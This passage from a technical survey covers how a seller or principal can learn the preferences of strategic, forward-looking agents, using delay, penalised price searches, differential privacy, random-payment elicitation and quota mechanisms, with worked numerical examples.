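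### Knowing the value without profiting from it

The seller can still learn the buyer's value. Zuo describes a menu that reveals it in one round. The buyer chooses a probability $a$ of receiving the good and pays $a^2/2$. If her value is $v$, her gain is $va - a^2/2$, which is largest at $a = v$, so she chooses a probability equal to her value. If the seller posts this same menu in every round, even a perfectly patient buyer reveals her exact value in the first round. But the seller then earns only $v^2/2$ a round, which averages 1/6 for uniform values, less than the 1/4 it would earn by always charging 1/2.

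Suppose a seller without a prior tries to use what it learns. In the first half of a long game, it draws prices with density $1/p$, and in the second half it charges the highest price the buyer has accepted. A truthful buyer with value 0.8 would pay 0.43 a round in the first half and almost 0.8 in the second, an average of about 0.62.

A patient buyer would set a lower limit $w$ and refuse any price above it. Each cent she takes off her limit saves her a cent in every round of the second half. It also costs her about $(0.8 - w)/w$ cents a round in the first half, because she refuses some prices that would have given her a gain. The saving exceeds the cost as long as $w$ is above 0.4, so she lowers her limit to 0.4. The seller then earns about 0.03 a round in the first half and 0.40 in the second. It averages 0.22 a round, half of the 0.43 it would have earned by ignoring her answers throughout.

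Amin and colleagues make the same point about a seller who draws prices uniformly at random. The seller quickly gets a good estimate of the buyer's preferences but cannot use it to set later prices, because the buyer answers truthfully only when the answers do not affect those prices.

### Premises behind the result

The proof depends on several assumptions, and the seller's position could change if any of them fails.

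- **Equal patience.** A buyer with a discount factor below 1 has a limited horizon, however long the game lasts, so the lower bound no longer grows with $T$. Drutsa (2019), in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, reports that the best posted-price algorithms then have regret of order only $\log\log T$. A seller who is less patient than the buyer can also beat the fixed price, by asking for the whole payment in the first round. Vanunts and Drutsa show that this multiplies its revenue by ten if the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.99. That gain comes from early payment and not from learning.
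- **Freedom to leave.** If the buyer could bind herself to pay later, a patient seller could profit by lending to her. With a discount factor of 0.9, she would agree to repay almost 34,000 dollars in round 100 for 1 dollar in round 1. Zuo rules out such loans by letting the buyer drop out at any time.
- **Fixed preferences.** When the buyer signs a long contract, she already knows her value in every round. She would have less of an advantage if her later values were still unknown to her.
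- **No other evidence.** The seller learns about the buyer only from her own choices. It could set her price from the choices of other buyers without giving her a reason to distort her own.
- **Perfect imitation.** The buyer knows her value, understands the algorithm and can make any choice that a buyer with another value could make. One who is still learning what the good is worth, or who cannot work out her best response, may not be able to exploit the seller in this way.
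- **Commitment.** The seller keeps to the algorithm it announced. Vanunts and Drutsa cite studies in which a seller who cannot do so earns less, so dropping this assumption makes matters worse for the seller.

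## How slow responses make an impatient agent nearly truthful

The seller can do much better against a buyer with a discount factor below 1, as long as it makes false refusals unprofitable by responding slowly to the buyer's actions.

### Why delay limits lying

Suppose that the agent's choice in one round cannot affect the principal's offers until $D$ rounds later, and that the agent's payoff in every round lies between 0 and 1. Seen from today, a payoff $D$ rounds away has weight $\gamma^D$, the next one $\gamma^{D+1}$, and so on. A lie today can therefore raise the agent's later payoffs by at most

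$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the lie cost the agent more than this today, the agent would do better to choose truthfully now and carry on as planned, since it would meet the same offers for the next $D-1$ rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues prove in this way that the agent never gives up more than $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ in any round. To keep the sacrifice below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the principal needs

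$$D \ge \frac{\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}{\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}.$$

| Discount factor | Delay for a tolerance of 0.01 | Delay for a tolerance of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 rounds | 11 rounds |
| 0.9 | 66 rounds | 88 rounds |
| 0.99 | 917 rounds | 1,146 rounds |

A much smaller tolerance adds fairly few rounds, but an agent with ten times the horizon needs about fourteen times the delay.

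The principal can still learn from such an agent if it allows for the tolerance. When the agent takes action $i$ at payments $\pi$, the principal can conclude only that $s_i + \pi_i \ge s_a + \pi_a - \varepsilon$ for every other action $a$. Similarly, a buyer who refuses a price of 0.5 reveals only that her value is below $0.5 + \varepsilon$.

### Pricing rules that deter false refusals

Amin and colleagues propose a very cautious rule for a buyer with a fixed value, which they call Monotone. The seller starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by some $\beta$ just below 1 after each refusal, and keeps the price for good once the buyer accepts. A false refusal costs the buyer a whole round's gain and lowers the price only slightly. In a long game, she accepts a price $p$ instead of waiting one more round if $v - p \ge \gamma(v - \beta p)$, which means

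$$p \le \frac{v}{1 + \gamma(1-\beta)/(1-\gamma)}.$$

If her value is 0.8, her discount factor is 0.9 and each cut is 1 per cent, she holds out until the price falls to 0.73. With a discount factor of 0.99, she holds out until the price falls to 0.40.

Smaller price cuts give the buyer less reason to hold out, but the price takes longer to reach her value. Amin and colleagues set each cut to about $1/\sqrt{T}$ and obtain regret of order at most $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$, where $T_\gamma$ is the buyer's discounted horizon. The seller does not need to know the discount factor. However, Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that no falling price can bring regret below order $\sqrt{T}$, even against a truthful buyer. If the price takes $k$ steps to fall from 1 to 1/2, the seller may lose about $k$ sales on the way and then charge about $1/k$ too little in the remaining rounds.

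Monotone does not suit a buyer whose value varies at random from round to round, because the seller learns little from one acceptance about how often she would accept that price. For this case, Amin and colleagues use a rule called Phased, in which each phase is twice as long as the last. The seller begins each phase by testing every price on a short list a set number of times, then spends the rest of the phase charging the price that earned the most. After the tests, the buyer has no reason to lie, since those answers do not affect later prices. During the tests, she could lie to make a low price look best, but she would have to lie many times, mostly long before she benefited from the lower price.

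Phased therefore needs long tests, both to get accurate estimates and to make the buyer lose more by lying. If the seller tests each price for about $T^\alpha$ rounds, its regret is of order $T^\alpha + T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A larger $\alpha$ wastes more rounds but deters a more patient buyer from lying. The result requires that a small change in price only slightly changes how often the buyer would accept, because she loses almost nothing by lying about a price close to her value.

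Mohri and Muñoz Medina instead make the buyer lose more by refusing a price. When she refuses one, the seller keeps offering it until she has refused it for $r$ rounds, and only then offers lower prices. She misses $r$ purchases and waits $r$ rounds for the lower prices. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $r = 66$, she refuses a price below her value only if the difference is at most 0.01.

They add this penalty to a search that Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton designed for truthful buyers. The seller loses a whole sale when the buyer refuses, but only the difference when the price is slightly low, so the search avoids refusals. It raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, returns to the last accepted price, then squares the step size and climbs again. The step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, and over 10,000 rounds the buyer refuses at most five different prices.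 With the penalty, regret is of order $T_\gamma \log T \log\log T$. The penalty has to grow with $\log T$ because a false refusal limits the price for the rest of the game.

*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) analyses a search that can recover from a false refusal. The seller again repeats a refused price as a penalty, then returns to the last accepted price. It keeps that price for a while whatever the buyer does, then raises it in smaller steps. If the buyer keeps accepting, the seller raises the price past the one she once refused.

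Suppose the buyer accepts 0.75 and refuses 0.8125, one step of 1/16 higher. With a long enough penalty, her refusal shows that her value is below 0.875. The seller then offers 0.75 for 16 rounds and loses at most 0.125 in each, or 2 in total. At each later stage, the gap shrinks in proportion to the increase in rounds, so the seller loses about the same amount in each stage. The number of rounds at the kept price goes from 16 to 256 to 65,536, so the number of stages and the regret both grow only like $\log\log T$. No rule can achieve a lower order of regret, even against a truthful buyer. The penalty doesn't need to grow with the length of the game. For a discount factor of 0.9, 29 rounds are enough.

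The seller can use this search without knowing $T$. Drutsa proves that if a seller that doesn't know $T$ never offered a price above one the buyer had refused, its regret could grow in proportion to $T$, whatever the buyer's discount factor and even with penalties. A buyer whose value is barely above a price gains almost nothing by accepting it, so a penalty cannot stop her from refusing. By refusing a few prices below her value, she could then keep later prices a fixed amount below it.

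The table gives the strategic regret of the three rules for a buyer with a value of 0.8. The figures for Monotone assume cuts of 1 per cent over 10,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent over a million. The other figures are upper bounds from the published theorems.

| Rule | γ = 0.9, 10,000 rounds | γ = 0.9, 1,000,000 rounds | γ = 0.99, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 700 | 7,300 | 73,000 |
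| Penalised search of Mohri and Muñoz Medina | at most 340 | at most 610 | at most 6,300 |
| Drutsa's search | at most 160 | at most 170 | at most 2,700 |

Against a buyer who does not discount, the smallest loss that the seller could guarantee over 10,000 rounds was 3,679.

In an auction with several bidders, each bidder is unsure what the others will do, so the seller cannot infer as much from a refusal. In later work, Drutsa avoids this problem by having the seller deal with one bidder per round. The seller sets everyone else's minimum price so high that no future gain could make up for paying it. It adjusts each bidder's price only in response to her own bids, and gradually drops bidders who turn out not to have the highest value. Regret is again of order $\log\log T$.

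### Adding delay to other learning algorithms

Haghtalab and colleagues extend the approach beyond pricing. They start with a learning algorithm for myopic agents, make it tolerate small errors in the agent's responses, and then delay its use of those responses long enough that the agent has no reason to make larger errors.

The simplest way to create the delay is to run $D$ copies of the algorithm in rotation. With $D = 66$, the first copy makes the offers in rounds 1, 67, 133 and so on, and the second makes those in rounds 2, 68, 134 and so on. Each copy uses only the responses to its own offers, so a choice cannot affect any offer until 66 rounds later. But each copy has to learn everything separately, so total regret can be up to 66 times that of a single copy.

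Batching usually wastes less. The principal decides its offers for a whole batch of rounds in advance. But a choice in the last round of a batch can still affect the next offer. The principal can solve this by running two copies of its learning algorithm on alternate batches, which at most doubles its regret.

The principal can also learn from one round in each batch and use the others to earn money. In Haghtalab and colleagues' pricing algorithm, the seller tests a price halfway between the lowest and highest values it thinks possible, then charges a price it knows the buyer will accept until it is safe to test again. Early tests are coarse enough that large errors do no harm, so the waits can be short. With a discount factor of 0.9, the seller waits 37 rounds after the first test and 83 rounds once the range has narrowed to 0.01. By then, the safe price is close to the buyer's value, so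 the seller loses little revenue during the longer waits. Regret is of order $\log T + T_\gamma \log T_\gamma$, which improves on Drutsa's search when the buyer's horizon is longer than about $\log T$.

The results in four other settings depend on what happens when the agent makes a small error. In strategic classification, the principal sets a rule for scoring people, who can spend money or effort altering their data to get a better score.

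| Setting | Effect of a small error by the agent | Order of regret, apart from logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing with a new random value each round | Slightly changes the chance of a sale | $\sqrt{T} + T_\gamma$ |
| Strategic classification with $d$ features | Slightly changes the data | $T_\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ |
| Security game with $n$ targets | Can change which target the attacker chooses | $n(\log T + T_\gamma)$ |
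| Any finite Stackelberg game in which the leader has about $m$ actions | Can change the whole response | $T_\gamma(\sqrt{m}/V + T_\gamma m^3)$ |

In the last row, $V$ is the volume of a ball that fits inside the set of leader strategies to which the follower responds as the leader wants.

### Errors near a boundary

A small error is easy to handle unless it has a large effect on the principal, which happens when the agent is almost indifferent between two actions that the principal values very differently.

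For example, suppose the provider offers 8 dollars for four days and 11.01 dollars for seven. After costs, the low-cost patient gains 4 dollars from four days and 4.01 dollars from seven. A patient who is willing to lose a cent may choose four days, which leaves the provider with 4 dollars instead of 5.99. The provider can prevent this by adding a few cents to the payment for seven days.

The principal's best offer is usually close to such a boundary, because it pays the agent no more than necessary. In the earlier security game, for example, the defender guards target A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, so the attacker gets 0.75 from either. A nearly truthful attacker might choose B, and the defender would then lose 0.75 on average instead of 0.25. Haghtalab and colleagues have the defender guard the target it would rather have attacked slightly less. If it guards A only 74 per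 cent of the time, the attacker gets 0.78 from A, and the defender loses 0.26. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds is just enough to make the attacker choose A.

A principal who is still learning doesn't know where the boundaries are. With many actions, they are surfaces in many dimensions, and close to them the agent may give whichever response misleads the principal most. Earlier algorithms for security games work out separately for each target which defences would lead the attacker to choose it. Haghtalab and colleagues show that these problems all have the same solution if the defender puts no resources into guarding targets that the attacker would not choose anyway. Each time the attacker picks a target, the defender learns that this solution guards that target at least as heavily as the current defence does, apart from a small error. The defender can therefore search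 for one solution instead of mapping many regions. The search takes about $n$ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with about $n^3$ for the best earlier method.

Other Stackelberg games lack this structure, so the leader has to try strategies at random until one falls well inside the right region. If the region is small, this takes a long time, which is why $V$ appears in the denominator of the regret bound.

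### An agent who reports a type and acts unseen

*Learning to Lead* uses delay in a setting where the principal has very little information. In each round, the agent has a new random type, and the principal announces a mechanism, which gives a lottery over the principal's actions for each type the agent might report. The agent reports a type, the principal draws an action from the matching lottery, and the agent responds with an action the principal cannot see. Both then see an outcome. The principal knows which types, actions and outcomes are possible, but not how common the types are, how long the game will last, the agent's discount factor, or either side's utilities. It sees its own rewards but not the agent's.

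In *Learning to Lead*, the principal can create a delay of $\ell$ rounds by repeating the current mechanism or by announcing a dummy mechanism that ignores the agent's report and picks an action at random. If payoffs lie between $-B$ and $B$, the agent gives up at most $2B\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$ by reporting falsely, and at most the same amount by taking a hidden action that is not its best. With $B = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the principal needs a delay of 73 rounds to keep this bound within a tolerance of 0.01.

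The principal then has to recover the utilities from reports that may be false. As before, adding a constant to all the agent's utilities or multiplying them all by a positive number changes none of its choices, so only their direction matters. When the principal has three actions, each type's preferences correspond to a single angle on a circle.

The principal finds these angles with what *Learning to Lead* calls sector tests. It offers the agent two nearly uniform lotteries, each tilted slightly in a different direction, and the agent picks the one whose tilt is closer to its own angle. Suppose there are two types, at 30 and 100 degrees.

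1. The principal tilts the lotteries towards 60 and 240 degrees. Both types pick the first, so the principal learns that every type lies within 90 degrees of 60, between −30 and 150 degrees.
2. It splits this half of the circle in two and tilts the lotteries towards the middle of each part, at 15 and 105 degrees. One type picks the first lottery and the other picks the second, so there is a type in each part.
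3. It splits each part again, and continues until the ranges are narrow enough.

The principal repeats each test for many rounds so that rare types have time to appear. With more than three actions, each type has several angles, and the principal needs another procedure to match the angles that belong to the same type. The number of rounds these steps take grows only as a power of $\log T$. The principal learns the list of utility vectors but not which true type each one belongs to. It doesn't need to know this, because the reports serve only as names for the lotteries on offer.

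The principal's tests leave a small set of possible utility vectors for each type. For the remaining rounds, the principal considers only mechanisms in which the lottery meant for each type beats every other lottery by a small margin, for every vector in that type's set. An agent who accepts only losses smaller than the margin therefore still reports truthfully. The principal still has to learn its own rewards, so it chooses among these mechanisms by an optimistic rule similar to UCB. With high probability, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ when $T$ is large, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the game.

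The benchmark is $T$ times the principal's highest expected payoff in a single round if it knew everything except the agent's current type and faced a myopic agent who broke ties in the principal's favour. By the revelation principle, this single-round payoff equals the expected payoff from the best incentive-compatible direct mechanism for one round. The benchmark may differ from the most the principal could earn over $T$ rounds from a forward-looking agent, which is usually too hard to calculate.

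The guarantee also depends on the following assumptions.

- There are finitely many types and actions, every type occurs with positive probability, and all rewards are bounded.
- Each type has a single best hidden action in response to each action of the principal.
- No type is indifferent among all the principal's actions, and no two types have identical or exactly opposite preferences over lotteries.
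- At least one mechanism meets the incentive constraints with room to spare, so that it still meets them after any small change.
- The agent has a fixed discount factor below 1 and knows the whole game, including the principal's algorithm.

### How impatient the agent must be

Delay helps only if the agent discounts the future more than the principal does. Amin and colleagues argue that this is often true in advertising. An advertiser may want to reach people who have just looked at its products, or to promote a film around its release, so it has little use for ad space much later.

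The effect of a delay depends on how long it lasts compared with the agent's patience, not on how many rounds it contains. Suppose an advertiser meets the seller 5,000 times a day and cares half as much about tomorrow's space as about today's. The advertiser's discount factor per round is above 0.9998, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires a delay of about 97,000 rounds, which is only 19 days.

The health provider would need a much longer delay. A patient who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year has a weekly discount factor of about 0.999, so the same tolerance would require a delay of about 225 years. If the patient also has a 1 per cent chance of dropping out each week, the delay falls to 16 years, which is still a large part of a forty-year treatment.

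The bound holds only if the agent also believes that the principal will wait before using the evidence.

The delay is hard to choose when the agent's discount factor is unknown. If the principal plans for 0.9 and waits 66 rounds, but the agent's discount factor is 0.99, the bound on what the agent would give up rises from 0.01 to about 52, which is useless when payoffs cannot exceed 1. Monotone avoids the problem, while the guarantee for the penalised search requires an upper limit on the discount factor. In simulations by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, however, the penalised search did about as well with a penalty of $\log T$ rounds as with one based on the true discount factor. The simulated buyer imitated whichever false value on a fixed list gave it the highest payoff, so the simulations did not test every way of lying.

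Haghtalab and colleagues instead run about $\log T$ copies of an algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. Each copy keeps a range of possible solutions. The agent may have manipulated the copies with short delays so that their ranges exclude the true solution, but the ranges of the slower copies still contain it. The principal starts with the slowest copy, adds faster ones for as long as all the ranges overlap, and then uses a solution from the overlap. In security games, this raises regret from order $n(\log T + T_\gamma)$ to order $n\log T(\log T + T_\gamma)$, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, so the regret due to the agent's patience now grows with the length of the game. Whether the principal can avoid this increase is an open question.

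Even with the right delay, the mechanism is only approximately incentive compatible. The agent's best response may include a small lie in every round, and a loss of 0.01 a round adds up to 100 over 10,000 rounds. To keep the total loss from growing with the number of rounds $T$, the principal has to reduce the tolerance to about $1/T$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, this raises the delay from 66 rounds to 110.

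## Learning from other agents, from random samples and from changing preferences

Delay works poorly with a very patient agent, because the principal would have to wait too long before using what it learns. A principal can still learn from such an agent if each choice has little or no effect on the agent's own later payments.

### Setting one agent's payments from the choices of others

Suppose the health provider has many patients but does not know how many have the low cost. It can keep its menu of 8 dollars for four days and about 11 dollars for seven, or it can offer only the seven-day option and pay just over 7 dollars for it. The second choice is better if more than half of the patients have the low cost.

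If every patient came for only one week, the provider could learn the share of patients with a low cost from the first patients and choose the better menu for the rest. Patients who never return have no reason to hide a low cost, because what the provider learns from their choices affects only other people's payments. If 70 per cent of patients have the low cost, the provider earns about 7 dollars per patient if it pays only for seven days and 5.40 if it offers the menu with both options. It would earn 8.20 if it could see each patient's cost, but other people's choices show only how common each cost is.

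Returning patients with the low cost want the provider to think that low costs are rare, because they gain 4 dollars a week from the menu with both options and almost nothing if the provider pays only for seven days. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) describes how similar behavior can hurt a seller who always charges the price that would have earned the most from past bids. Bidders who value the good at less than the price lose nothing by bidding even lower, and those who want the good can bid exactly the price. The price may therefore fall close to zero, even if the seller meets a different bidder each day.

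The principal can avoid this by setting each agent's payments without using data on that agent's own choices. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, apply the idea to second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is larger. Each bidder draws a new value in every round from a distribution that the seller does not know.

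Their example has two bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the seller learns one reserve price from everyone's bids and both bidders are truthful, the reserve settles at 0.5 and the seller earns 0.417 a round. But one bidder can bid 0.378 whenever her value is between 0.378 and 0.667. This pulls the reserve down to 0.378, raises her average gain from 0.083 to 0.109 and cuts the seller's revenue to 0.383. The seller would earn 0.333 with no reserve, so her underbidding removes about 40 per cent of the benefit of having one.

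If a bidder's personal reserve depends only on the other bidder's bids, she gains nothing by bidding low. She might still gain by bidding high, because her bids set her rival's reserve. Suppose the seller first removes every bidder who bids below their own reserve and then sells to the highest remaining bidder. If she bids 1 whenever her value is above 0.5, her rival's reserve rises to 1 and he never wins. She then buys at her own reserve of 0.5 each time, and her average gain rises from 1/12 to 1/8.

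Kanoria and Nazerzadeh therefore have the seller offer the good only to the highest bidder, and keep it if her bid is below the reserve set for her. A bidder then gains nothing by getting a rival excluded. Truthful bidding is an equilibrium even for perfectly patient bidders, and for many common distributions of bidders' values, the seller's revenue approaches what the seller would earn from the best reserve if it knew the distribution. This is a more modest goal than Drutsa's, which is to collect the highest bidder's full value.

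A seller can also learn from bidders whose values don't change. In an earlier paper of the same name, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) assume that the goods are all of a high type or all of a low type, and that only the bidders know which. The seller permanently raises the reserve after any bid above a threshold. A bidder could avoid triggering the rise by bidding low, but another bidder would probably trigger it anyway. In their numerical examples, this rule raises revenue by up to 23 per cent compared with the best constant reserve. If the seller already knows the distribution of values, changing the reserve does not increase revenue.

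These methods need at least two bidders who do not collude. Two bidders who agree to bid low lower both the second-highest bid and each other's reserve. Bidders must also be similar, since the seller uses one bidder's values to predict another's. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh show that small differences do little harm, because the loss grows with the square of the difference.

### Differential privacy

A seller who has to charge everyone the same price cannot leave out each buyer's own data. It can instead make the price depend very little on any one bid. Computer scientists developed a measure of such influence, differential privacy, to protect people whose data appear in published statistics. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two records of past bids that differ in only one bid. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible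 results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$, for example, changing one bid can raise the probability of any result by at most about 1 per cent of its original value. The same limit applies to a bidder's expected gain because it is an average over possible results.

Huang and colleagues use this to limit how far bids stray from bidders' true values. Suppose each bidder takes part on at most $\tau$ days and can gain at most 1 on each. With $\delta$ set to $\varepsilon/T$, a false bid raises her later gains by less than $2\varepsilon\tau$. To make false bids costly, the seller sets the day's price at random with a small probability $\alpha$, choosing from a list of prices spaced $\alpha$ apart. A bid more than $2\alpha$ away from the bidder's value then costs her at least $\alpha^3/2$ on average, because the random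 price may fall between her bid and her value.

Suppose $\tau = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.000025$. A false bid can gain a bidder at most 0.0005 later, and a bid more than 0.2 from her true value costs her at least 0.0005 today. So no bidder, however patient, bids more than 0.2 from her true value.

The privacy comes from random noise. For each possible price, the seller keeps a running total of what that price would have earned so far, adds noise to the totals and charges the price with the highest noisy total. It builds each total from blocks of days, so the total for the first 14 days combines days 1 to 8, 9 to 12 and 13 to 14. Each bid enters only about $\log T$ blocks, which lets the seller use much less noise than if it added noise to each daily total separately.

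With the numbers above, Huang and colleagues' formula still adds noise of about a billion to each total, so the seller would need tens of billions of rounds to tell good prices from bad ones reliably. Advertising exchanges together sell that many ad spaces in a day, but a health provider could never collect so much data.

Privacy alone is not enough to prove that lying is unprofitable. The usual definition of privacy holds all other data fixed, but a false bid changes later prices, which may change how other bidders behave. Huang and colleagues' bound covers these effects only if bidders cannot see what happens on days when they are absent. When several bidders compete on the same day, the auction must also keep each bidder's bid from noticeably affecting the others' results.

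If every bidder comes on only a few days, regret compared with the best fixed price is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the same patient bidder comes every day, $\tau$ equals $T$ and the guarantee is useless. The lower bound of Amin and colleagues implies that no useful guarantee is possible in this case.

### Paying for honest answers

The principal can also ask an agent about its preferences and pay it in a way that rewards truthful answers. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a simple procedure for this. Suppose the provider asks a patient for the smallest payment that would make seven days of treatment worthwhile, then draws a payment at random between 0 and 20 dollars. If the draw is at least as high as the answer, the patient takes the treatment and receives the amount drawn. If the draw is lower, the patient gets neither the treatment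 nor a payment.

The patient's answer affects whether there is a deal but not the payment. A low-cost patient, for whom the treatment costs 7 dollars, gains 4.23 dollars on average by answering "7". Answering "9" makes the patient miss a profitable deal whenever the draw is between 7 and 9, and answering "5" can lead to a deal that pays less than the treatment costs. Either mistake costs 10 cents on average.

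This small penalty deters lying only if the provider does not use the answer later. If the provider later pays the patient whatever he or she asked for, answering "9" costs the patient 10 cents once and brings an extra 2 dollars every week. The menu in which a buyer chooses a probability $a$ and pays $a^2/2$ has the same weakness, because it is equivalent on average to this procedure with prices drawn between 0 and 1.

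The provider can solve the problem by questioning a random sample of patients and using the answers only to set payments for everyone else. If 70 of 100 sampled patients have the low cost, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the provider can be fairly confident that the true share is above half. The sampled patients' terms must not depend on their own answers.

Experimenters often ask many questions and carry out only one of the answers, chosen at random. For example, the provider could show a patient a fixed list of three weekly offers, record the patient's choice from each and then pick one of those choices at random to carry out. The patient has no reason to lie, because any choice might be carried out and none changes the other offers.

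This reasoning assumes that people consider each question separately. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, tested that assumption online with 1,003 people by comparing choices under random payment with choices that people knew would count. Random payment distorted the pattern of answers to two of four questions and the relationship between answers in five of six pairs. In one pair, people chose first between a certain 5 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of 7 dollars, then between a 25 per cent chance of 5 dollars and a 20 per cent chance of 7 dollars. Under random payment, 59 per cent made matching choices, against an estimated 69 per cent without the distortion. An experimenter would therefore have underestimated how consistent people are, even though the participants had nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

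### When later questions depend on earlier answers

An experimenter can save time by basing each question on earlier answers, but this gives people a reason to lie even within a single session. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) gives an example, shown here with dollar amounts. A person values a lottery at 3 dollars. The experimenter searches for this value by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 8 dollars, each time offering a choice between the lottery and a sure amount. At the end, the experimenter carries out one of the person's three choices at random.

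| How the person answers | Amounts offered | Choices | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully | 4, 2, 3 | 4, lottery, 3 | 3.33 |
| As if the lottery were worth 5 | 4, 6, 5 | lottery, 6, 5 | 4.67 |

Echenique and Prasad fix this by making the payment depend only on where the search ends. If it ends at $x$ dollars, the person receives $x$ dollars with some probability and the lottery otherwise. The probability falls so steeply as $x$ rises that no one gains by exaggerating by more than one step. People still exaggerate by one step, but the experimenter can correct for this. Halving the permitted error requires only about one more question.

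This method needs few questions, but it gives people very little reason to answer carefully. The condition in the proof implies that, with eight steps, each step up must divide the probability of getting the sure amount by at least 16. The person in the example would then gain at most about a fortieth of a cent by giving the best answer.

For more complicated preferences, the experimenter can list possible preferences and choose an outcome for each, so that people like the outcome for their own preferences best. The person compares the outcomes one pair at a time, always keeping the one they prefer, and receives the last one kept. Lying can only make them discard an outcome they like better. But the list grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so six unknowns with ten possible values each require a million entries.

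Echenique and Prasad find a much faster method for learning the probabilities a person assigns to $n$ possible events. It uses the spherical scoring rule, which pays $\beta_i/\lVert\beta\rVert$ if event $i$ happens, where $\beta$ is the list of reported probabilities and $\lVert\beta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent expects a payment of 0.825 from reporting 80 per cent, 0.80 from reporting 100 per cent and 0.71 from reporting 50 per cent.

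The experimenter has the person choose between two sets of payments in each question, rather than state the probabilities directly. Each set is one the rule would give for some probabilities that fit the answers so far. The person's last choice determines the payment. By then, the only probabilities left are close to the ones the person's answers have been based on, so it is best to answer according to the true ones. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $n^{3/2}\log n\,\log(n/\varepsilon)$ questions. Separate binary searches would need only about $n\log(n/\varepsilon)$, but people could manipulate them.

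### Quotas when preferences change

If the patient's costs change over time, the provider has another way to check what the patient reports. Suppose each day of treatment costs the patient 1 dollar in some weeks and 2 dollars in others, and each cost is equally likely every week, regardless of earlier weeks. The provider knows this, but only the patient knows the cost in a given week.

Over 100 weeks, the provider can require the patient to report a low cost exactly 50 times and a high cost exactly 50 times. It pays 7 dollars for seven days of treatment after a low report and 8 dollars for four days after a high one. A false high report gains the patient 4 dollars but uses up one of the 50 high reports, so in some high-cost week the patient must report a low cost and accept 7 dollars for treatment that costs 14. Together, the two false reports lose the patient 3 dollars, so the patient does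 better by reporting honestly.

The provider pays almost no information rent. It keeps 10 dollars in a low-cost week and 4 in a high-cost one, an average of 7. It would earn only about 5 with the best one-week menu.

This is an instance of the mechanism in Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. Agents report on many independent copies of the same decision, and their reports must match the known frequency of each preference. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss from private information becomes negligible as the number of copies grows, even without payments. All equilibria approach the intended result, and groups of agents cannot gain by coordinating their reports.

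A quota forces some lies, because 100 weeks rarely contain exactly 50 of each kind. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, correct a bound in the original paper and confirm that the share of lies still shrinks to zero. In the patient's case, the quota forces about 4 false reports in 100 weeks on average, and about 40 in 10,000.

False frequencies are also easier to detect in a long record. A patient who reports a high cost 60 per cent of the time is two standard deviations above the expected number after 100 weeks, but 20 after 10,000. A longer record does not help if preferences are fixed, because the patient can then imitate another type perfectly.

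Even when preferences change, a patient can swap reports without changing how often each one is made. Doval and Smolin call this an undetectable deviation. Suppose the patient is sicker in high-cost weeks, and the provider wants seven days of treatment in those weeks and four in low-cost weeks. By swapping the reports, the patient would save 3 dollars for each pair of weeks and still meet the quota.

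Unlike delay, a quota over time works better with agents who discount the future less. A patient with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 would accept losing 7 dollars six or more weeks later to gain 4 dollars now, and so would use up too early the high reports that the quota allows.

The provider must also know how the weeks are related. Suppose it knows that half of all patient-weeks have a high cost, but not that each patient's cost is permanent. Under the quota, a low-cost patient would gain 4 dollars in half the weeks, while a high-cost patient would lose 7 dollars in half the weeks and refuse to take part. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who delegates several decisions to an agent without knowing anything about how their circumstances are jointly distributed. It finds that a principal who plans for the worst case gains nothing by linking the decisions. It also cites a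 2017 result by Carroll that, when payments are possible, a principal who knows how common each type is in each decision, but not how the types are related, does best to treat the decisions separately.

### Contracts signed before preferences are known

When an agent does not yet know its future preferences, the principal can charge it in advance for the gains it expects. Suppose a buyer draws a new value between 0 and 1 for the good sold in each of ten rounds. Before she learns any of these values, she expects the ten goods to be worth 5 in total. The seller can charge a fee of almost 5 at the start and then give her every good. If her value were fixed and she knew it, the seller could earn only 2.5 on average.

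If the buyer already knows her value for the first good when she signs the contract, the seller can charge 1/2 for that good and almost 4.5 for the other nine together. She then earns an average rent of 1/8 from the first round and almost nothing from the rest.

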